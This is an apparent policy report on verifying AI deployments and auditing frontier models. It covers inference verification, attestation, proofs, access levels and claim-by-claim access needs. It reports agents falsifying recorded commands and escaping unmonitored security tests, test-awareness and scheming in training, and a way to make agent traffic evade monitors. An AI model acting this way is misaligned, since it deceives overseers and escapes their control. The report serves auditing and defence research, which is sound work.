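Suppose the approved model scores "Austin" at 5 and "Houston" at 3, and the seed adds 0.2 to the first and 1.9 to the second. The totals are 5.2 and 4.9, so the reply should be "Austin". Rounding might shift a score by 0.01, which is too little to change the reply. A compressed model might score the two at 4.6 and 3.1. With the same seed, the totals would be 4.8 and 5.0, and the reply would be "Houston". The auditor records a gap of 0.3 between the approved model's totals for the expected token and the returned one, and averages such gaps over many tokens.

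Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched when the provider was honest. They could distinguish a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly after about 300 tokens, with false alarms limited to 1 per cent. Subtler changes, such as 8-bit storage of the model's working memory of the conversation, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On their largest model, which had 30 billion parameters, the basic method missed a small change in sampling temperature when the provider and the auditor used different chips.

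The auditor needs the seed as well as the weights. Setting the temperature to zero removes the need for a seed, but a dishonest provider could then run the examined model only for requests at temperature zero.

Exact repetition is also possible if the provider keeps better records. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got results identical to the last bit by fixing the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work between chips, and number of requests in each batch. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider has to log one extra number each time the model runs. Some compressed models used operations whose order was unpredictable, so their results didn't repeat exactly.

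Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. An auditor could therefore check a result without owning the same chips. This is harder with large services because they split prompts, reuse stored context and guess several tokens ahead. *Vosti* (2026) argues that repeatable results require control over the whole serving system, since fixing the arithmetic does not help if the scheduler gives it different inputs.

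### Enclaves that attest to what they run

A secure enclave can sign a statement of which program it loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the procedure, called remote attestation. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing that number and a hash of the enclave's initial code and settings. The auditor can trace the signing key to the chip's manufacturer. Because the random number is new, the developer can't pass off an old report as a new one.

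*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading the model, the test program and the test questions into an enclave and publishing the signed results in a public register. Users could then check that they are talking to the model that passed. In tests by Cai and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter model, an enclave reduced tokens per second by about 15 per cent with one request, but by less than 3 per cent with 64 at once. Loss of speed is therefore a weak reason for a busy service to refuse to use an enclave.

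Attestation identifies the program that is running, so what it tells an auditor about the model depends on what that program does. If the program loads the weights from a disk without hashing them, or forwards hard questions to another server, the signature will still be valid. Somebody therefore has to read the serving program's source code, compile it and record the hash, much as a laboratory does for a slot machine. This takes much less work than understanding the model.

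The hardware is the other weak point. Nvidia's description of its protected chips excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, so the chips may offer no protection against an attack like TEE.fail.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor can check a cryptographic proof without trusting the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, which ties the developer to one set of weights, as a hash would. With each reply, the developer can supply a proof that a model with those weights produced the reply from the user's prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

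Until recently this was far too slow for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source system. The descriptions of FlashProve's limits below come from a rival, Solberg (2026), whose *Sable* presents a competing system and compares the two.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 32 billion |
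| Work compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What the proof covers | By default, one token after a passage of 1,024 | The whole reply, including random sampling |

The figure for FlashProve's extra work comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Proving 4,096 tokens with Sable took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs on a closed model would reveal its weights, so Sable currently suits open models.

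Both systems replace the model's decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes its output slightly. With random sampling switched off, Sable's version of one model chose a different next token from the original at 13.7 per cent of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version disagreed with its own original at 7 to 9 per cent of positions. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so the auditor has to test that version and the developer has to serve it.

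Song (2026) tries to avoid this in *FlashProve-Next* by proving replies from ordinary serving software, including hidden prompts and random sampling. Song reports that a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and has begun to test the method on larger models. The 0.6-billion-parameter model is much too small to show that the approach would work for a leading commercial model.

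### Proofs about training

None of these methods shows how the developer made the weights. A proof of training would link the weights to a particular program and data set, which is the closest substitute for compiling a slot machine's source code. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that the proof for one 512-token challenge took about 131 seconds for its largest model, which had 13 billion parameters. A training run on a trillion tokens contains about two billion passages of that length, and proving them all at this speed would take one machine roughly 8,000 years.

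Spot checks are more realistic than repeating the whole training run. Suppose a developer saves the weights 1,000 times during training. The auditor picks some of the intervals between saved copies at random, repeats the training for each and compares the results with the developer's copies. If the developer had trained on forbidden data during ten intervals, an auditor who repeated 50 would have about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, using 5 per cent of the original computation. That chance of being caught might deter a developer with a lot to lose, but a clean result would be weak evidence that no forbidden data was used.

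### Checking a week of public service

Suppose an auditor holds the hash of a model's approved weights and wants to know whether the public got that model all week. The service sent 700 million replies. With the developer's cooperation, the check could work like this:

1. Before the week begins, the developer gives the auditor hashes of the compressed versions, standing prompts, filters, routing rules and serving software. The auditor makes each compressed version from the approved weights and confirms its hash.
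2. For every reply, the servers log the full input, the output, the seed, the batch size and the versions used. Every hour, the developer sends the auditor a hash of the log, so that nobody can rewrite it later.
3. After the week, the auditor picks 300 replies at random and runs them again on a machine that the auditor controls at the developer's premises, using only files with approved hashes.

If 1 per cent of the replies came from another model, a sample of about 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 0.1 per cent, the auditor needs about 3,000 replies for the same chance. At 500 tokens each, that is 1.5 million tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million. Computing is therefore a small expense compared with keeping the records and setting up a machine that both sides trust.

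Reproducing replies exactly is worth the extra record-keeping. If three replies in a sample of 300 came from a substituted model, a statistical test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of replies from the examined model would also produce about three false alarms, and the auditor couldn't easily tell them from the real substitutions. If the examined model's replies can be reproduced bit for bit, even one mismatch needs an explanation.

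A dishonest developer could still make the second run match by logging a false standing prompt with an instruction for the approved model to repeat the substitute's reply word for word. The auditor therefore has to compare the logged prompt with the approved one. The seed should also depend on a number from the user or the auditor, so that the developer cannot choose it after seeing the reply.

The developer could also leave the substituted replies out of the log. To test for this, the auditor can send 300 requests from ordinary accounts and check that each one appears in the log. If 1 per cent of traffic is missing, the auditor will probably notice, unless the developer can recognise the auditor's accounts. Signed receipts would help, because any customer could then check that their own conversation was in the log.

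Rerunning the model doesn't show that the filters were on, so the log should include each filter's score and the auditor should rerun the filters too. Since the sample consists of real conversations, the machine could report only whether each reply matched, and let the auditor read the text only after a mismatch.

The published tests of these methods used models whose weights are public. It is uncertain how smoothly the methods would work on a commercial service that runs several versions of a model at once on many kinds of chips.

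### Which updates should void an audit?

Providers can change a prompt or a routing rule in minutes. *API-TAIL* notes that they usually don't document such choices, so outsiders can't tell how often deployed systems change. Some changes are unintentional. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens. As a result, some English prompts got replies with Thai or Chinese characters. An auditor who checked only the hash of the weights would have missed the bug.

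The laboratory GLI has a strict rule for slot machines. Its conclusion about a random number generator applies only to the version identified in the report, and lapses if that identification changes, unless GLI also examines the reasons. Applied to a chatbot, this rule would void the entire audit whenever someone edited a sentence in the standing prompt. It would make more sense to tie each finding to the parts of the system it depends on:

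| What changes | Findings that lapse | Findings that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's abilities and behaviour | What the filter and monitoring code does |
| Compression | Behaviour, until someone compares the two versions | Where the original weights came from |
| Standing prompt | How the model normally treats users | What the weights can do after fine-tuning |
| Filter | What the public can get from the service | What the model can do without a filter |
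| Routing | Which users get which model | Findings about each model separately |
| Serving software or chips | Exact matches with earlier replies | Behaviour, if new tests find only rounding differences |

Auditors could inspect small changes after release, as in Nevada's ACES scheme, and agree in advance on tests for new weights, as in the FDA's change control plans.

Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, along with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and automatic monitoring of the service the public uses. The Nevada Gaming Control Board already requires something similar for games that run on a server. A log must record who added, removed or altered any control program, when and why, and administrator access must require two people.

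An AI developer could automatically send its auditor such a log, with a daily list of hashes from the servers. The auditor could add a daily test of 200 requests. With open weights, the tests would cost less than $60 a year in fees at the price reported in *API-TAIL*. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a service running the examined model would still fail about 18 tests a year, so a failure should lead to a closer check, such as rerunning logged replies, before anyone accuses the developer of cheating.

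### When the developer returns false activations

Verification is harder for an auditor who reads activations through a hosted interface, because the developer could alter the activations before returning them. Suppose a probe for deception would give a high score at layer 40. The developer could subtract the pattern the probe detects, and the probe would then find nothing. The auditor would still receive the model's true replies, so comparing them with the public service's replies wouldn't reveal the change.

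However, false activations are hard to keep consistent, because each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers. If the developer alters the activations at layer 40 but returns the true ones for layer 41, those at layer 41 won't follow from those at layer 40. The developer could recompute all the later layers from the false values, but then the final text may change, and the values at layer 40 still won't follow from those at layer 39.

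*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a way to check that the model examined is the model in use without giving the auditor all the weights. The developer commits to every activation from a run. The auditor then picks random points, and the developer must reveal the activations and weights needed to check the calculation there. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds.

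The check is that fast because the auditor tests only a sample, so it can miss small changes. If a developer altered ten of the 10,000 numbers in one layer and recomputed everything after it, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 random numbers in that layer for a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one. Removing a pattern that a probe can read will often change many more numbers, which makes it easier to catch. The auditor should choose which numbers to check only after the developer has committed to the activations. Each check also reveals a few of the weights, so a developer of a closed model would want to limit the number of checks.

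Repeating the developer's runs exactly is a stronger check. Cankaya reproduced intermediate activations as well as final outputs, so an auditor with a trusted machine could repeat a few of them and compare every number. If the machine is powerful enough, the auditor could also run the probes on it from the start.

A less demanding option is to have the developer attach a short fingerprint of the activations to each reply. On their smaller models, Karvonen and colleagues could detect a 4-bit version from the fingerprints of just two tokens. But they point out that a provider could take text from any source, run it through the approved model and return valid fingerprints. Faking them this way takes as much computing as honest service, which removes the motive for a company that wants to save money but would hardly deter a developer that wants to hide a dangerous behaviour.

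Such a developer could also train a well-behaved copy of its model and use it only for audits. The copy's activations would pass every consistency check, because they would come from the weights the auditor was shown. The auditor would have to compare those weights with the ones used to serve the public, for example by rerunning logged prompts from ordinary customers and comparing the new replies with the logged ones.

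## Which claims about an AI system need which depth of access?

Once an auditor knows which model is running, how deeply they need to examine it depends on what they want to establish. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an audit starts from a specific claim, for example that an image classifier stays accurate when someone adds a stated amount of noise to the pictures. An auditor can test this claim by giving the classifier noisy pictures and checking its answers. A claim that a language model has no hidden objective is much harder to test.

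*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how to run outside assessments and calls depth of access a central difficulty. Of the two most detailed proposals, both from January 2026, one ties access mainly to how big an advance a new model is, and the other to how much confidence an audit should provide.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information about it and time for testing. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

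| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Queries to the model, to versions saved during training and to a helpful-only version; raw chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data; token probabilities; control over sampling; the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and filters; fine-tuning with any loss function |
| **Information** | Topics excluded from training; standing prompt; safeguards and their measured performance | Settings used to run the model; detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds |
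| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Possible use** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |
| **EU Code's term** | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is the paper's interpretation of the EU Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues add that meeting one of the first two standards doesn't necessarily mean a developer complies with the Code.

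The evidence for the boundaries is mostly precedent. AL1 reflects the Code's wording and what developers commonly provided. AL2 draws on access that individual companies had given at least once, such as letting outsiders fine-tune a model or giving government institutes filter scores. AL3 has support from experiments on open models, but as of January no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. The levels therefore describe what companies have been willing to give better than they describe what an auditor needs to check a particular claim. Charnock and colleagues leave the question of what each claim requires to future research.

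The order of the levels is questionable. The paper's definition of grey-box access includes reading activations, but AL2 doesn't list them. An auditor at AL2 could therefore retrain a model, which can remove its refusals, but couldn't run a simple probe on it, even though a hosted probe returns only a score.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues use AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how far others can rely on an audit's conclusions. The levels cover the whole company as well as its models, because auditors who find that a public chatbot behaves well can still miss a riskier model that only employees use.

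| Level | Main access | Length and rough cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions, chain of thought, token scores, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled testing; any deliberate concealment |
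| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, computing records, interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion |
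| AAL-4 | The same, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4, the top two levels, not yet feasible. They thought that heavy investment might make AAL-3 ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic this autumn resembled AAL-2 in length and in the use of interviews and computing records. But METR was measuring the pace of research, so it did not need access to activations, and Anthropic could decline its requests.

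The boundaries come from other kinds of assurance. Financial auditors distinguish limited from reasonable assurance, and AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms-control treaties. These are sensible models, but nobody has tested the table's predictions about what AI audits at each level catch.

The scale also combines deep access with protection against deception, though an auditor may want only one of them. An auditor who wants to confirm that a filter checked every message last month needs complete logs and a way to detect tampering, both of which belong to the upper levels, but doesn't need any activations. A researcher could read every activation of a model without learning whether the company serves that model to the public.

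### What developers say they should share

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the fullest account of the industry's position. The Forum is an association of leading AI developers, and its report describes practices its members use or are considering, without setting a standard. It distinguishes two ways of checking a developer's safety claims:

- **Confirming the developer's own work.** The assessor repeats important tests, or reviews the methods and the reasoning. This takes documents and sometimes a nearly identical version of the model.
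- **Testing with the assessor's own methods.** This usually takes more hands-on access. A representative version of the model and existing documents "may be sufficient", while a version with limited safety training may help.

In both cases, the Forum wants assessors to get only the minimum information necessary, and wants to protect weights and training data.

This principle is reasonable and has support outside the industry. Hurel and colleagues also recommend giving evaluators no more access than their task requires, but add that security concerns shouldn't impede safety-critical evaluation. The main disagreement is over who decides what is necessary. In the Forum's account, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving evaluators whatever access they request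 unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do.

The burden should lie with the developer, because an auditor often can't tell in advance which records will matter. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they asked for a fuller set of transcripts after finding limitations in the first set. A list of necessary documents agreed beforehand would probably have left out the additional transcripts.

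The Forum also concedes that documents describe how a company designed its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they actually work. This seriously limits an audit that relies on documents.

Developers became more open this autumn, but with conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

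### When is black-box testing enough?

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps with different audits. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the size of these networks, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they had access to.

In one audit, researchers estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. They made 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps. For reasonably large auditors, making more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

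The result was different for detecting lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The measure is the probability that the auditor scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5. Without activations, the auditor reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. With activations from only the layer nearest the output, it reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding activations from earlier layers barely improved the results on average.

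These figures are evidence for modest internal access over full white-box access, but they apply to the kind of lie the researchers had trained the auditor on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on others. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it wouldn't normally give, detection was slightly worse with activations than with token probabilities alone. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar form of deception should therefore expect a probe to perform much worse than it does on familiar examples.

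Auditors have good reasons to start with black-box tests. These tests cover the product that people use, and many more organisations can run them, including ones that no developer has approved. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests don't produce. Prompting also did at least as well as most internal tools in the experiments with planted flaws.

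But for strong black-box testing, auditors need more than a public chat window. They also need the raw chain of thought, a helpful-only version of the model, control over the filters, and permission to write any part of the conversation. Versions of the model from different points in training are especially useful. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that during part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of outputs that mentioned being tested rose from 2 to over 20 per cent. They add that scheming can increase during training and then disappear from the model's written reasoning. An auditor who saw only the finished model would miss this. The developer can offer the earlier versions through the same interface as the final one, without revealing weights or activations.

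*AI Integrity* (2026) is more sceptical of black-box tests, which it considers unlikely to find even basic backdoors (hidden model behaviours that a trigger activates). It recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) also calls for controlled but substantial access to model internals and training data.

A backdoor's secret trigger phrase is hopeless to guess, but it may be easier to find in the training data than in the activations. Charnock and colleagues doubt this, and expect backdoors to remain very hard to find with queries even when the evaluator has the full data set. In Anthropic's auditing game, however, AI agents that searched the right part of the training data often found the planted documents almost immediately. The game had one planted flaw, which nobody had tried to disguise in the data, so a saboteur's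 backdoor could be much harder to find.

### Do the older regimes' conditions hold for AI?

| Condition | Slot machines | Voting systems | Medical devices | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Detailed, with numerical limits | Detailed | Mainly about process and evidence | Mostly companies' own policies |
| Stable versions | Yes; changes need approval | Yes; changes need approval | Mostly; some approved in advance | Prompts and filters can change daily |
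| Readable logic | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in AI devices | Only in the surrounding software |
| Legal compulsion | Licence and approval | State laws and buyers' demands | Permission to sell, inspections | Mostly contracts; last-resort powers in the EU |

Nevada can require a laboratory to read all of a slot machine's control code because its rules specify what the laboratory should check. For example, a machine must pay back, on average, at least 75 per cent of the money players bet. There is no comparable numerical threshold for whether a language model is safe.

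But regulators could write equally narrow rules for the software around the model. For example, they could require that every customer's message pass through the filter and that the service send requests only to models on a registered list. An auditor could read all the code that implements the rules and compare hashes afterwards, as in Nevada.

The main thing missing for AI is a regulator that can insist on this. Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its safety framework requirements, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues. This audit duty is still much weaker than Nevada's power to keep a machine off the casino floor.

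An auditor can check some claims about an AI system against records, much as officials check an election result against paper ballots. Suppose a hiring tool recommended 600 of 2,000 men (30 per cent) and 480 of 2,000 women (24 per cent) for interviews. An auditor can establish the difference of 6 points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, from the decisions alone. To decide whether the difference is unfair, they would also need to know how well qualified the applicants were.

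Nothing similar exists for future refusals or hidden objectives. Software independence is still a useful principle for AI agents that work inside a company, because an undetected fault in an agent shouldn't be able to falsify the record of what it did. In the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to make the recorded commands and outputs differ from the real ones. METR and Redwood Research found that these techniques affected about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed. A log kept on a separate machine, where the agents couldn't change it, would serve much the same purpose as the paper ballot.

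The FDA's approach to medical devices is the closest to current AI practice, since AI developers also list hazards, describe their safeguards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. But the FDA can inspect the factory, demand more evidence and keep a device off the market, while an AI auditor working under a contract can only make requests. The developer of a general-purpose model also can't list its hazards as fully as the maker of a pump can.

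Accurate documents can also mislead. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agents' traffic went unmonitored, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the security tests in which the agents escaped. The percentage is an average over all traffic, and the danger lay in the small part that was unmonitored. A regulator that keeps deeper access in reserve therefore needs to use it on a few high-risk parts of the system, even when the documents show no problems.

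### Eight claims and the access they need

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also recommends that audits start from claims. For each claim below, the second column gives the least access with which a careful auditor could meaningfully support it. The security risks listed are judgements and assume that the weights stay with the developer.

| Claim | Shallowest useful access | What deeper access adds | Security cost | What stays unverifiable |
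|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public chatbot refuses to explain nerve agents | Black-box access to the product | Filter scores and unfiltered versions, which speed up the search for weaknesses | Low; testers learn ways past the safeguards | Prompts nobody has tried |
| The model can't help make a pathogen, even after retraining | Fine-tuning through a hosted interface | Attacks on activations; other loss functions | Medium; the retrained model may be dangerous | What better methods could bring out |
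| A hiring tool treats men and women alike | Many black-box queries, or records of its decisions | Possible reasons for a difference | Low for the model; applicants' data need protection | Results for very different applicants |
| The model has no hidden objective | Black-box access to versions from throughout training, plus searches of the training data | Probes, steering and descriptions of activations | Medium; high if auditors see training methods | That no such objective exists |
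| The developer excluded virology from training | Searches and document counts on the developer's machines | Repeating parts of the training | Medium; reveals data sources | Data missing from every record |
| The reported test scores are right | Black-box access to the same version, with the questions and scoring rules | Logs of all runs, which can reveal selective reporting | Low, unless the questions are dangerous | Runs nobody logged |
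| The public gets the audited model | Full logs, and a trusted machine on site that reruns replies | Enclaves or cryptographic proofs | Medium; logs contain private conversations | Substituted replies missing from logs and samples |
| Monitors cover every internal agent | The monitoring code, traffic records and live tests | Interviews and transcripts, which reveal unrecorded exceptions | High; gaps are useful to attackers | Activity that left no trace |

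Several of these rows are open to dispute.

Black-box tests are enough to check a claim about refusals if the claim concerns the product as a whole. If the developer says that the model itself refuses, the auditor needs to switch the filters off. In either case, the auditor can conclude only that a certain number of skilled people failed to get an answer in a certain time.

**Retraining.** The representative model and documents that the Forum describes would not be enough to test this claim, because prompts can miss knowledge that a little fine-tuning restores. The claim matters most if someone might steal the weights, if the company plans to publish them, or if its safety case is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the company relies on filters instead, the auditor should spend the time attacking them.

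**Hidden objectives.** A single claim that a model has no hidden objective is too broad to audit. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) breaks down a related worry, that a model might subvert its developer's control, into four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
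4. Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI covers the same four areas. Checking the first claim requires examples of training tasks and the code that scores them. Testers can check the second mostly by querying the model, though a model that recognises tests may pass them even if the claim is false. The third requires logs, and the fourth requires attacks on the monitors. Activations could help with the second and fourth, but they are a small part of what the auditor needs.

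The word "never" also makes the third claim hard to verify, because an auditor would need complete records. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face incident was missing from the transcripts, because containers had reset or runs had ended early. With records like these, an auditor could say only that they had found no attempts in the activity that was recorded.

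**Excluded data.** Charnock and colleagues reserve a detailed breakdown of the training data for AL3, while Brundage and colleagues allow access to parts of the data at AAL-2. An auditor needs neither to test a narrow claim like the one about virology. Supervised searches that return only counts are enough, and developers could offer them even at AL1.

**The audited model.** Internal access can make some kinds of cheating harder. Goyal and colleagues tested this on another group of small classifiers, with a dishonest developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final prediction scored 0.50, no better than chance. These classifiers have no exact equivalent of token-level scores, but access to both their raw output scores and hidden layers raised the auditor's average by about 0.19. This gain is useful but leaves the auditor far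 from certain, and each classifier had only five inputs. For a commercial model, rerunning logged replies on a trusted machine gives a much clearer answer.

**Monitoring.** Checking claims about monitoring requires some of the most sensitive access in the table, but no weights or activations. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Changing a single setting could make an agent's traffic appear to come from somewhere other than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which made monitoring much less likely. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The monitors also missed calls that agents made to other agents.

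A developer has good reason to protect such details, because an attacker or a misbehaving model could use them. But the flaw existed before METR found it, and Anthropic couldn't fix it until someone found it. On-site work on company computers is probably the safest way to allow this kind of search, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue. It can also be expensive. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation, and their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries used roughly $400,000 in computing credits.
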